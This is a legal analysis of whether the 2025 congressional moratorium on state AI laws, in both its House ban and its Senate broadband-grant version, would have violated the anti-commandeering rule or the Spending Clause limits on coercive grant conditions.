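# Was the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws constitutional? The commandeering and Spending Clause objections

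## What did Congress propose, and what limits its power over state law?

In May and June 2025, Congress debated a federal moratorium that would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing laws that regulate artificial intelligence. The House of Representatives passed it as an outright ten-year ban. Senate Republicans reworked it into a condition on federal grants for broadband internet, and on July 1 the full Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the larger bill. Neither version became law, so no court has ruled on whether either was constitutional.

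Supporters wanted to prevent a "patchwork" of conflicting state rules. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had both called for a moratorium. Frazier and Thierer (2025) reported in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that American legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. Opponents replied that the states were acting because Congress had not. There was also a legal dispute, because the states are governments in their own right and the Constitution limits how Congress can control them. Critics argued that the House ban was an order Congress may not give to a state, and that the Senate's grant condition threatened so much money that a state could not realistically refuse.

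### The House version

The ban was in section 43201(c) of H.R. 1, the *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, a very large tax and spending bill. For ten years from enactment, "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" any of its own laws or regulations "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". The same section would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. States would have received none of that money, and the ban did not depend on the funding.

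The moratorium would have limited states' power to "enforce" AI laws, but legislatures could still have passed them, and existing ones would have stayed on the books. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made this point in a briefing paper, *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025), and added that few states would bother to adopt laws they could not enforce. She treated the restriction as reaching beyond attorneys general and state agencies to laws that let a private victim sue over a sexually explicit deepfake. The bill's text supports that reading, because it lists "civil liability" among the requirements that a state could not impose on AI.

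The moratorium's definitions were broad. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs "in whole or in part" on AI. An automated decision system could be any process, even one without AI, that used statistical modeling or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation that materially influenced or replaced a human decision. A lender's credit scoring, which uses decades-old methods, would seem to qualify.

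Against this breadth the House set several exceptions. They covered:

- laws whose "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as licensing and zoning so as to ease its adoption;
- requirements that federal law imposes, or that a generally applicable law imposes in the same way on AI and on other systems with comparable functions;
- fees and bonds, if they are reasonable, reflect costs and treat AI like comparable systems;
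- any provision of state law, to the extent that breaking it carries a criminal penalty.

The House added the exception for criminal penalties and the words about interstate commerce shortly before it passed the bill. A committee spokesperson told the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) that the changes were meant to protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Read literally, the exception would also have let a state keep almost any AI rule by attaching a criminal penalty to it.

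It is less clear how much the other exceptions saved, because the House joined the first three with "and". Read literally, this meant a law had to satisfy all three. An ordinary consumer protection statute would fail that test, because its main purpose has nothing to do with easing the adoption of AI. Frazier and Thierer treated each exception as enough on its own, and concluded that technology-neutral laws on fraud, privacy or discrimination would survive. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who backed the ban, gave the same assurance at a House hearing, though it rested more on the sponsors' intentions than on the text they drafted. A court could also have reached that result by holding that a general fraud statute does not "regulate" AI.

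The moratorium plainly targeted laws that single out AI. Colorado had required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and Utah had required some businesses to disclose that a customer was dealing with generative AI. Cantwell listed both, along with state laws on how government agencies buy and use commercial AI, such as Maryland's requirement of impact assessments. The laws on agencies matter for the constitutional argument because through them a state governs itself rather than an industry. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the IAPP's Washington office, was less sure that the ban reached that far, writing in *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* that an earlier draft's intended effect on states' internal use of AI was hard to determine.

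### From a ban to a funding condition

Republicans put the moratorium in H.R. 1, a budget reconciliation bill that the House passed on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214. Opponents cannot filibuster a reconciliation bill, so it can pass the Senate by a simple majority. But under the Byrd Rule, a senator can have a provision struck if it has no effect on the federal budget, or only an incidental one, unless 60 senators vote to keep it. A bare ban on state enforcement involves no federal money, but a promise not to enforce AI laws can count as a term of a federal grant, so the Senate's drafters looked for a grant to which they could attach the moratorium.

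The House drafters presumably hoped that the $500 million for federal computers would make the moratorium permissible under the Byrd Rule, which allows a non-budgetary provision if it is a necessary term or condition of a budgetary one. An analysis in Lawfare found it implausible that a department needed a ten-year halt to state AI laws to upgrade its own software. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) attributed the Senate's redrafting to the expectation that the House ban would fail.

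On June 5 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released the replacement. It amended the law behind the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, a $42.45 billion state grant program that Congress created in 2021. *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (TCAI, 2025) printed the full text. The replacement added $500 million to the program, allowed states to spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure, and barred the Commerce Department from committing any BEAD funds to a state that did not observe a ten-year moratorium. It also let the department "deobligate," or withdraw, money already committed to a noncompliant state. The moratorium kept nearly all of the House's wording, but it dropped the exception for criminal penalties and loosened the one for generally applicable laws. That exception now named the common law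 as an example and no longer required equal treatment of comparable systems.

The Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its rules, cleared this approach over the weekend of June 21, then reopened the question within days. Democrats had argued that the condition would apply to the whole $42 billion and not just the new money. On June 25 Cruz published a revision. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) noted the new labels "voluntary" and "temporary pause", and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, Cruz's own announcement, described an "optional $500 million state AI program". The $500 million was already in the June 5 text, but the revision was supposed to make it the only money at stake. By June 27 the parliamentarian had decided that the provision complied with the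 Byrd Rule only if its conditions applied to the new $500 million alone, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Whether the revised wording met that requirement remained in dispute.

Cruz still lacked votes in his own party. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had objected since May that the ban would endanger her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. In the last days of June the two senators agreed on a compromise. *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program* cut the pause from ten years to five and applied it only to states that took some of the new $500 million. It expressly allowed general laws on child online safety, unfair and deceptive practices, and rights in a person's name, image, voice or likeness to keep applying to AI. It also replaced the earlier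 "and" with "or", so that a general law no longer had to promote AI to survive. But it protected such laws only where they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", a phrase companies could have litigated in almost every case.

Blackburn withdrew from the agreement, saying that the provision could still let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives" and that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking the states', according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*. She and Cantwell then offered an amendment to strike the whole section. The Senate adopted it early on July 1, during the long series of amendment votes that precedes final passage of a reconciliation bill. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against. The margin overstates opposition to the moratorium,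 because Cruz urged colleagues to remove the provision after the deal collapsed. President Trump signed the rest of the bill on July 4.

### Four constitutional provisions and three federal tools

Congress has only the powers that the Constitution gives it. The most important one for a ban on state AI laws is the Article I power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court reads this power broadly, and the House added the phrase "entered into interstate commerce" late in the process, evidently to bring the ban within it. Zweifel-Keegan thought the link to interstate commerce was weaker for AI than for the taxes on internet access that Congress suspended in 1998. The commandeering and Spending Clause objections do not depend on that doubt. A critic can accept that Congress may regulate AI companies nationwide and still deny that it may do so by instructing state governments.

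Under the Supremacy Clause in Article VI, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption, or express preemption when Congress writes it into the statute. The clause does not itself give Congress power to legislate, so a federal law preempts state law only if another part of the Constitution authorized Congress to pass it.

The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states, or to the people, the powers the Constitution does not give to the federal government. The Supreme Court has drawn a rule against "commandeering" from this amendment and the Constitution's structure. Under that rule, Congress may not order a state government to make, keep or administer a law, or to refrain from making one. But Article I lets Congress tax and spend for the general welfare, and Congress can attach conditions to the money it gives the states, including conditions it could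 not impose by direct command.

Suppose a state requires every chatbot to announce that it is a machine, and Congress wants to end that requirement. Congress could regulate the companies with a statute that entitles them to offer chatbots anywhere in the country if they give whatever notice federal rules prescribe. The Supremacy Clause would then override the state's requirement without Congress ordering the state legislature to do anything. If Congress instead ordered the legislature to repeal the law, that would be commandeering, which no federal interest can excuse. Congress could also offer the state $10 million for broadband on condition that it not enforce the law. The state may decline the money and keep its law, and such an offer is normally valid. It becomes invalid as coercion if the financial pressure is so great that the state has no real choice.

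It is hard to say whether the House version preempted state law or commandeered the states. It was addressed to states and set no federal rules for AI companies. Yet those companies would have benefited, and Congress has often used similar wording to remove state rules from a national market. Frazier and Thierer classed the ban as express preemption without hesitation, citing the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which forbids state and local requirements that keep companies out of the telephone business. The leading case on the other side is Murphy v. NCAA (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting.

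The Senate version raises the coercion question. The main precedent is NFIB v. Sebelius (2012), which concerned the threatened loss of states' Medicaid funds. The answer depends largely on whether a state stood to lose a share of $500 million or a share of $42.45 billion. The June 5 draft may also have raised the commandeering question, because its moratorium bound every "eligible entity", the BEAD program's term for a state or territory that can receive grants, whether or not it accepted them. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued on this basis in *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* that the ban would apply even to a state that refused the money.

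Later drafts tied the pause to acceptance of the new funds, but they were still worded as prohibitions. Arnold and Bullock (2025), lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, concluded in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that AI companies could probably have invoked the moratorium in court. A state that took the grant and then enforced an AI law might therefore have faced an injunction as well as the loss of the funds.

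## Would an outright ban have been an unconstitutional command to the states?

The rule against commandeering comes from three Supreme Court decisions, the earliest from 1992. None of them concerned a law quite like the moratorium, so critics and defenders of the House version both argue from the Court's reasoning, especially in Murphy v. NCAA.

### From radioactive waste to sports betting

In New York v. United States (1992), the Supreme Court reviewed a law meant to make states provide for the disposal of their low-level radioactive waste. It upheld the law's financial incentives and its "access incentives", which let states with disposal sites shut out waste from states that missed federal deadlines. But it struck down the "take title" provision, which required states to either take ownership of the waste or regulate it as Congress instructed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that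 Congress had mostly been able to act only through the states under the Articles of Confederation, and that the Constitution instead gave it power over individuals. She concluded that Congress had no power to give orders to state governments.

Printz v. United States (1997) applied the same rule to state officials. Congress had required state and local police to run background checks on handgun buyers, and the Court held that Congress could not force them to do so, however routine the task.

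Both laws required states to act, whereas the AI moratorium would have prohibited certain state actions. The Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act of 1992 (PASPA) was also a prohibition. Under PASPA, a state could not lawfully "sponsor, operate, advertise, promote, license, or authorize by law" betting on sports, with exceptions for Nevada and a few other states that already allowed some form of it. Congress relied on the states' own bans rather than making sports betting a federal crime, and let the Attorney General and the sports leagues sue any state that tried to lift its ban.

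New Jersey tried twice to allow sports betting at casinos and racetracks. In 2012, after its voters approved the change, it legalized the betting, but the leagues won an injunction. In 2014 it repealed its old prohibition for those venues, but the lower courts held that a selective repeal was also an authorization, so the state had to keep enforcing a ban that its voters and legislature no longer wanted.

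The leagues argued that PASPA was not commandeering because it never required a state to act. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), Justice Samuel Alito, writing for seven of the nine Supreme Court justices on this point, called the distinction between requiring and forbidding state action "empty". He reasoned that Congress controls a legislature as fully by forbidding it to repeal a law as by ordering it to pass one. He compared PASPA to posting federal officers in state legislative chambers to stop votes on offending bills.

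The leagues also defended PASPA as ordinary preemption. Alito answered that, to preempt state law, a federal provision must exercise a power that the Constitution gives Congress and must be "best read as one that regulates private actors", either by restricting them or by giving them rights. A state law that conflicts with those restrictions or rights then gives way. PASPA's ban on state authorization failed the second requirement. A bookmaker who opened a shop in New Jersey would not have violated it, and could not have cited it as permission to take bets. A companion provision did restrict private operators who acted under a state's authorization, but the Court judged the ban on authorization separately.

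### Why airline deregulation passes the test

Critics of the moratorium have to account for the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which the Court approved in the same opinion. Congress worried that states would bring back the rules it was removing, so the Act provided that no state could "enact or enforce" any law relating to an airline's rates, routes or services. On its face this is an order to state governments, and a more intrusive one than the House version of the moratorium, which barred enforcement but not enactment.

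The Supreme Court nonetheless held that the airline provision was valid preemption, because the effect of such a clause does not depend on how Congress phrases it. Alito wrote that the Act in substance gave airlines a federal right to engage in certain conduct, subject only to federal constraints. The dispute over the moratorium is largely about whether it would have given AI companies the same kind of right.

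### Rubenstein's case against the ban

David Rubenstein, who teaches constitutional law at Washburn University, argued that the moratorium was an unconstitutional command to the states. In *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium*, published in Just Security a week after the House vote, he reasoned from Murphy that Congress may not order states to refrain from legislating and may displace their laws only by regulating private actors, for example by giving them an explicit right. The moratorium gave AI companies no such right and placed no duty on them, and Congress had passed no other law to govern AI in private markets. Rubenstein concluded that the moratorium was only an instruction to the states, and he did not consider it a close case.

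Rubenstein distinguished the airline law because it was part of a comprehensive federal scheme for the airline industry. He read the Court as finding a right for airlines because of that scheme, and AI had nothing comparable. In *Federalism & Algorithms*, a longer article in the Arizona Law Review, he added that a private right must be "more than an incidental consequence of a prohibition on state action". Any ban on state regulation leaves somebody freer than before. If that were enough, he argued, the distinction between preemption and commandeering would disappear.

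In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) raised the related concern that the moratorium would have barred state laws whether or not they conflicted with any federal policy.

### Internet taxes and AI within one state

Supporters of the moratorium often cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states and cities from imposing certain taxes on internet access and online commerce, initially for three years. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, rejected the comparison in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* (2025). She pointed out that the tax ban was short and covered one well-defined kind of law, while the moratorium would have lasted a decade and reached anything from insurance premiums to the order in which a city inspects its buildings.

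These differences matter more for policy than for the commandeering question. Rubenstein himself describes the rule as a categorical bar that invalidates even a mild intrusion on state sovereignty. If so, a narrow command is as unconstitutional as a broad one, and breadth cannot turn valid preemption into a command. The tax ban is a difficult precedent for the critics, because Congress freed private parties from state taxes without replacing them with federal ones. Goodman acknowledged that some scholars think Murphy would invalidate such a law too. Congress has since made the ban on internet access taxes permanent, and a court would probably hesitate to adopt a theory that put it in doubt.

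Goodman also questioned whether Congress had the power to act. She argued that internet transactions were inherently interstate, but that many uses of AI are not. Tennessee might want to regulate educational software that a Tennessee company makes for Tennessee schools. Texas was considering a bill to make state agencies disclose when residents were dealing with an AI system.

The commerce power is broader than the Tennessee example suggests. In Gonzales v. Raich (2005), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to prohibit marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because such growing could, in the aggregate, affect a national market. Software sold to schools is more obviously commercial. Even Rubenstein, who thinks the moratorium unconstitutional, writes that Congress "clearly has the power to regulate AI under the Commerce Clause". The ban was also limited to interstate commerce,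 so a court could have held that it didn't cover a purely local product. The Texas bill is a better example for the critics because it concerns how a state runs its own agencies.

### Does preemption need a federal scheme?

Jared Riggs, then a third-year student at Yale Law School, replied to the critics in *Moratoria After Murphy*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. He agreed with Rubenstein that Congress may not command states to refrain from legislating, and he thought it a bad idea to preempt state AI laws without a federal standard. But he denied that the Tenth Amendment forbids such preemption.

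He argued that the House's wording doesn't settle the question, because the airline law had the same form. The Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause on the ground that the accompanying federal rules were too thin. Congress can create a right without building a regulatory program around it, as it did in the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gave citizens of every race the same right to make and enforce contracts. Riggs suspects that the supposed requirement comes from confusion with field preemption, in which Congress has written no preemption clause and a court infers preemption from how extensively federal law regulates the field. In those cases, the court uses the federal scheme as evidence of what Congress intended, which is unnecessary when Congress has stated its intention.

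Riggs also imagines that Congress regulates drug labels and validly preempts state labeling rules, then later repeals the federal requirements but keeps the preemption clause. He thinks it obvious that the amended law would not command the states. A critic could answer that the clause was valid only because it protected a right to sell drugs under federal rules, and that this right ended when the rules were repealed. But the history of the airline law favors Riggs. Airlines remained subject to federal safety regulation, but Congress was lifting federal control over fares and routes while barring states from regulating them. The federal scheme for the industry was comprehensive, but that did not mean federal rules had replaced the state rules it displaced.

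Riggs also relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that the Commerce Clause itself invalidates state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively, even when Congress has done nothing. In Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines (1959), the Supreme Court used it to strike down an Illinois law that required a particular kind of mudflap on trucks, though Congress had set no mudflap standard. Riggs reasoned that if courts can void a state law when no federal scheme exists, Congress can surely do the same by statute.

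The doctrine has weakened since then. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the Court upheld a California law on the confinement of pigs even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. Rubenstein expects most state AI laws to survive such challenges. But this does little to weaken Riggs's argument, since Justice Neil Gorsuch justified judicial restraint partly on the ground that Congress is better placed to weigh the interests involved. The analogy is limited instead because a court applying the doctrine examines one state law at a time for its effect on interstate commerce, while the House moratorium would have suspended thousands of possible laws without examining them. Bibb therefore supports the claim that Congress needs no replacement rules, but it does not settle whether this ban gave private parties a right.

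### A right to be free from certain laws

Under Murphy, the ban would have been valid only if it gave private parties a right. The House version does not clearly give them a right to use AI in any specified way. Because it made an exception for criminal penalties, the same use of AI might have been lawful in Utah and a crime in Colorado.

Riggs answered that the right need not be a right to engage in particular conduct. The airline law protects airlines from state laws relating to rates, routes and services. It does not protect any particular fare, because an airline that charged passengers different fares according to race could still be liable under state law. He compared this to the free exercise of religion, which protects against laws that single out religion but does not entitle a Catholic to speed on the way to Mass. On this view, the moratorium would have given people and companies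 a right not to be subject to state laws that single out AI. Riggs was considering a freeze on new laws only. The House version would also have suspended existing ones, which if anything makes the right more uniform.

Murphy contains some support for this reading that Riggs did not use. Discussing Arizona v. United States (2012), an immigration case, the Supreme Court said that federal registration rules give noncitizens a right to be free from any other registration requirements. That right is also defined by the laws it excludes. But Arizona involved a full set of federal standards, so Rubenstein could cite the same passage against this reading.

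He worried that such a reading erases the line between preemption and commandeering. PASPA is a good test, because a theory that would have saved it must be wrong. In Riggs's terms, PASPA would have given people a right not to be subject to state laws that authorize sports betting. That makes little sense, since a law that permits betting imposes nothing on anyone. PASPA benefited the leagues only by keeping other people under a prohibition. PASPA is therefore still unconstitutional under Riggs's reading.

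If Riggs is right, however, the rule against commandeering is narrower. Congress could forbid states to regulate private parties on any subject within its powers, and the rule would apply mainly when Congress makes states impose burdens, keep them in place or change how they govern themselves. This is hard to reconcile with a passage in the Supreme Court's opinion, which distinguished earlier cases because none involved laws directing states "either to enact or to refrain from enacting" a regulation of conduct within their borders. The House version looks like a direction to refrain, but so does the airline law, which the Court approved.

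The purposes behind the rule do not clearly favor the critics either. Alito gave three: protecting liberty by dividing power, making clear to voters which government is responsible, and preventing Congress from passing the costs of regulation to the states. PASPA plainly conflicted with the last two, because New Jersey had to maintain and pay for a policy that Congress preferred. A moratorium would have cost the states nothing to administer. Voters might not have understood why their state had stopped enforcing its AI laws, but any preemption statute can cause that confusion. The critics have a stronger argument based on the division of power. Rubenstein argues that the rule forces Congress to agree on how to regulate AI before it blocks state regulation, and the House version would have let Congress act without that agreement.

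### Hiring tools and state agencies

The House version would have applied to very different kinds of state law, and its constitutionality may depend on the kind. Suppose a state requires employers to audit AI hiring tools for bias and fines those that do not. Under the moratorium, a company could have used its tool without the audit and cited the federal statute in its defense if the state tried to fine it. Federal employment discrimination law would still have applied. The company's position is close to that of an airline that wants to set its own fares. It is nearly the reverse of the New Jersey bookmaker's, because PASPA stopped a state from lifting a prohibition, while here Congress would have lifted one itself. Rubenstein can still object that the company's freedom is a by-product of an order to the state, but it is difficult to call the benefit to companies incidental when it was the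 reason for the moratorium. I expect most courts would side with Riggs on this kind of law.

A state's rules for its own agencies raise a harder problem. Suppose a state requires its agencies to disclose when they use AI, as the Texas bill would have done, and the moratorium stops the state from enforcing that requirement. The moratorium would free the agencies from the rule without giving any private person a right to do anything. A software vendor might find it easier to sell to an agency, but it would have no right to the sale. Congress would only have interfered with the legislature's control over the state's own officials.

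Defenders could cite Reno v. Condon (2000), but it does not fit the moratorium. The Court upheld federal limits on the disclosure of drivers' personal information in that case because they bound states and private companies alike. The moratorium would have stopped only governments from setting and enforcing rules on AI use, while a private company could still have done so internally for its employees.

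A court might have avoided the problem by reading the ban narrowly. In Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League (2004), the Supreme Court held that the Telecommunications Act of 1996 did not prevent Missouri from barring its own cities from the telephone business, because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to intervene between a state and its subdivisions. The House text was no clearer about state agencies. Otherwise, a court could have blocked the ban just where it reached a state's internal rules and left the rest in force. In Murphy, the Court struck down all of PASPA because it doubted that Congress would have wanted the remaining parts on their own, but Congress would very likely have wanted a moratorium that covered only private companies.

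### Would federal rules for developers answer the objection?

Several proposals in 2026 combined preemption with federal regulation. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, it would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but spare general laws, common-law remedies and rules on how people deploy and use AI. Developers of frontier models, the most advanced systems, would face reporting obligations, mandatory outside audits and possible civil penalties, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* by Samp, Tobey and colleagues. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, give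 AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

Such bills remove Rubenstein's main complaint. A developer that must report to a federal agency and submit to audits can plausibly claim a right to build models under those rules and no others, much as an airline can. The Great American AI Act fits this argument imperfectly, because its preemption covers AI model development generally while its audit and reporting requirements apply to frontier developers. A small company would escape state rules without taking on the same federal duties. This does not matter under Riggs's theory, but under Rubenstein's, a court would have to decide whether a federal scheme for the largest developers is enough to support a right for all developers.

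Federal rules must regulate private actors to preempt state laws. Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Cantwell proposed that a federal AI center help agencies develop voluntary best practices. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF) that this would let agencies occupy the whole field and so preempt state laws by implication. His argument seems doubtful after Murphy, because voluntary guidance neither restricts private actors nor gives them rights, so a state law would have nothing to conflict with.

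Congress could also meet much of the objection by granting private actors a right or an immunity, without imposing duties on anyone. Rubenstein accepts that an explicit right to engage in an activity can count as regulation of private actors, and Riggs suggested a clause making everyone immune from civil liability under state AI laws passed after a certain date. It is less certain that Rubenstein would accept an immunity that broad, since he insists that satisfying the rule takes more than careful drafting.

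Neither approach would make it constitutional to ban a state's rules for itself. PASPA restricted private bookmakers as well as states, and the Court still struck down its orders to the states. The Great American AI Act mostly avoids this problem because it does not restrict state rules on the use of AI, including rules for state agencies. The problem could still arise on a smaller scale if a state university built its own model and the legislature wanted to set conditions on how it was built.

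## Would tying the ban to broadband money have been coercive?

Senate Republicans presented their version as a voluntary bargain, which the rule against commandeering does not forbid. The Supreme Court has set separate limits on grant conditions, but it has found only once that Congress used a grant to coerce the states.

### From the drinking age to Medicaid

In 1984 Congress decided to withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from any state where people under 21 could lawfully buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued. In South Dakota v. Dole (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the law and set out the tests that courts still use. Killion (2021), in *Funding Conditions*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, lists four limits:

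- Congress must state the condition clearly, so that a state knows what it is accepting.
- The condition must relate to the program that Congress is funding.
- The financial pressure must not amount to coercion.
- The condition must not lead a state to do something that another part of the Constitution forbids, such as censoring speech.

Under the fourth limit, the Supreme Court has held, Congress may not pay states to act unconstitutionally, but it may use funding conditions to pursue goals it could not order directly. The Court therefore rejected South Dakota's argument that the drinking-age condition was invalid because the Twenty-first Amendment gives states authority over alcohol. A state violates nobody's rights by raising its drinking age or by leaving an AI disclosure law unenforced. Even if the House ban was commandeering, the same ban could have been valid as a condition that states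 freely accepted.

The Court thought the financial pressure in Dole was too small to be coercive, but it found coercion in NFIB v. Sebelius (2012). That case concerned the Affordable Care Act's expansion of Medicaid, the joint federal and state health insurance program for people on low incomes. The Act required states to cover nearly all adults under 65 with incomes below 133 percent of the poverty line. A state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid money, including what it already received for existing patients.

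Seven justices found the threat to states' Medicaid funding coercive. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the controlling opinion that Medicaid made up over 20 percent of the average state's budget and that the federal government paid between 50 and 83 percent of the cost. A state that refused could therefore lose more than 10 percent of its budget, while South Dakota had stood to lose less than half of one percent of its own. Roberts called the Medicaid threat "a gun to the head", but he declined to say where between the two cases coercion begins.

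He also objected to Congress using existing Medicaid money as leverage. He reasoned that Congress may restrict how states spend a grant, but that threatening to end other large, independent grants pressures states to change their policies. The government replied that the expansion only amended Medicaid, which Congress had reserved the right to do. Roberts considered it a new program in substance, because Medicaid had served particular groups of needy people and would now become part of a plan for universal coverage. He thought states could not have foreseen this when they joined. The Court held that Congress could offer the expansion money on the new terms but could not take away a state's existing Medicaid money for refusing.

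### Which money could a state lose?

The Senate version also combined old money with new. By the end of 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, had "obligated", or legally committed, the original funds to the states. But states could not spend most of the money until NTIA approved their final plans. Congress would now add $500 million and a moratorium. Three subsections determined how much a state risked by refusing, and the June 25 draft worded them as follows:

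- Subsection (q) barred a state from enforcing its AI laws for ten years if NTIA obligated "amounts made available under this section" to it after enactment.
- Subsection (p) barred the obligation of BEAD money for spending by any state "or any other subgrantee" that did not comply. Subgrantees are mostly the companies that build the networks.
- Subsection (g) let NTIA deobligate "grant funds awarded" to a state that did not comply.

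Cruz's office told Broadband Breakfast that the moratorium could apply only to the new $500 million because NTIA had already obligated everything else, and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed this. Cantwell's staff replied in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that "this section" meant the whole BEAD statute. States had not yet obligated any money to subgrantees, they argued, so subsection (p) would freeze the original funds at that step. The staff also described another way the moratorium could reach existing funds, using Utah's $317 million award as an example. NTIA could withdraw the award under subsection (g) and offer it again as newly obligated money, with the moratorium attached. If Utah still refused, the money could go to states that complied.

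In *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* (2025), Stephanie Weiner, a former chief counsel of NTIA, also thought the broader reading plausible. She pointed out that drafters who wanted to condition only the new funds could have cited the subsection that appropriated them.

In *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) took a position between those of the two senators. They read subsections (p) and (q) as binding only states that accepted newly obligated funds. But subsection (g) did not limit the source or date of the funds that Commerce could withdraw. A state that took any of the $500 million and then violated the moratorium, even unintentionally, could lose its entire original award. A state that declined the new money would face less risk, but Commerce might still withdraw its award for poor performance and attach the moratorium when it obligated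 the money again.

The last draft, which Cruz negotiated with Blackburn in the Senate, contained the cross-reference Weiner had found missing. Subsections (p) and (q) covered only the new appropriation, and the new ground for deobligation applied only to a state that had received some of that money. But such a state could still lose any "grant funds awarded" to it. The Center for American Progress had agreed with Cantwell's reading of the June 25 draft, but in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025) it judged that a June 27 redraft fixed nearly all the problems it had found.

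Cantwell still objected, according to Neenan (2025) in *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*. Her office argued on June 30 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could distribute the $500 million by formula and refuse to approve any state plan that left it out. Cruz's office maintained that taking the money was voluntary and that only states that took it could lose BEAD funds. The amendment did not expressly let Lutnick force the money on a state, but it also did not create a separate application for the new money.

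If Cruz was right about the last draft, a state would have had good reason to refuse the offer, because accepting risked a great deal and refusing would have lost it very little. But the risk of accepting doesn't make an offer coercive, since the test is how much a state would lose by refusing. The coercion objection is serious only under the broad reading of the June 25 draft, or if Lutnick could have done what Cantwell feared.

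### The numbers for West Virginia and Utah

West Virginia received one of the largest BEAD awards relative to its budget, about $1.21 billion. McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, puts the state's annual budget at $20.4 billion. Utah's award was small relative to its budget, at $317 million for a state that spends about $30 billion a year. The estimates below assume that NTIA would have set aside the $25 million the bill reserved for negotiating bulk purchasing agreements, then divided the rest of the new money in the same proportions as the existing awards.

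| | West Virginia | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of the new money | $14 million | $3.5 million |
| New money as a share of one year's budget | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Original award as a share of one year's budget | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| Original award spread over five years, as a share of each year's budget | 1.2% | 0.2% |

On Cruz's reading, West Virginia and Utah would both have risked a far smaller share of their budgets than South Dakota did in Dole. On Cantwell's reading, West Virginia's potential loss would have been more than half the NFIB threshold if a court compared the whole award with a single year's budget. But BEAD was a one-time grant, while states receive Medicaid money every year. Spread over the five years of the final moratorium, the loss would be 1.2 percent of West Virginia's budget a year, much closer to the share in Dole than to the one in NFIB. Utah's yearly share would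 be below the one in Dole. Spread over the ten years of the June 25 draft, both states' yearly shares would be half as large.

Roberts's other reason would have given the states a better argument. On Cantwell's reading, Congress was threatening all of an existing broadband grant, rather than 5 percent of it, to make states accept an unrelated policy on AI. But the drinking age did not govern how South Dakota spent its highway money either, and the Court upheld that condition because the sum was small. Roberts also stressed that states had built elaborate systems around Medicaid over decades. States had spent years planning for BEAD, but losing a construction grant would not leave them with millions of patients to insure. A coercion claim by West Virginia would have been plausible but difficult, and one by Utah would probably have failed.

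### Were the terms clear, and did they come too late?

The notice requirement applies regardless of how much money is at stake. In Pennhurst State School v. Halderman (1981), the Supreme Court compared a federal grant to a contract and held that Congress must state its conditions unambiguously and may not surprise states with new ones after they have accepted. Weiner observed that every state already had an active BEAD grant agreement and that none of the agreements mentioned an AI moratorium. If the June 25 draft covered the original awards, it would have changed the terms after acceptance. NTIA had already rewritten other BEAD rules midway through the program, but that does not make a late condition constitutional. The final draft largely avoided this problem because a state would have seen the moratorium before it took any new money.

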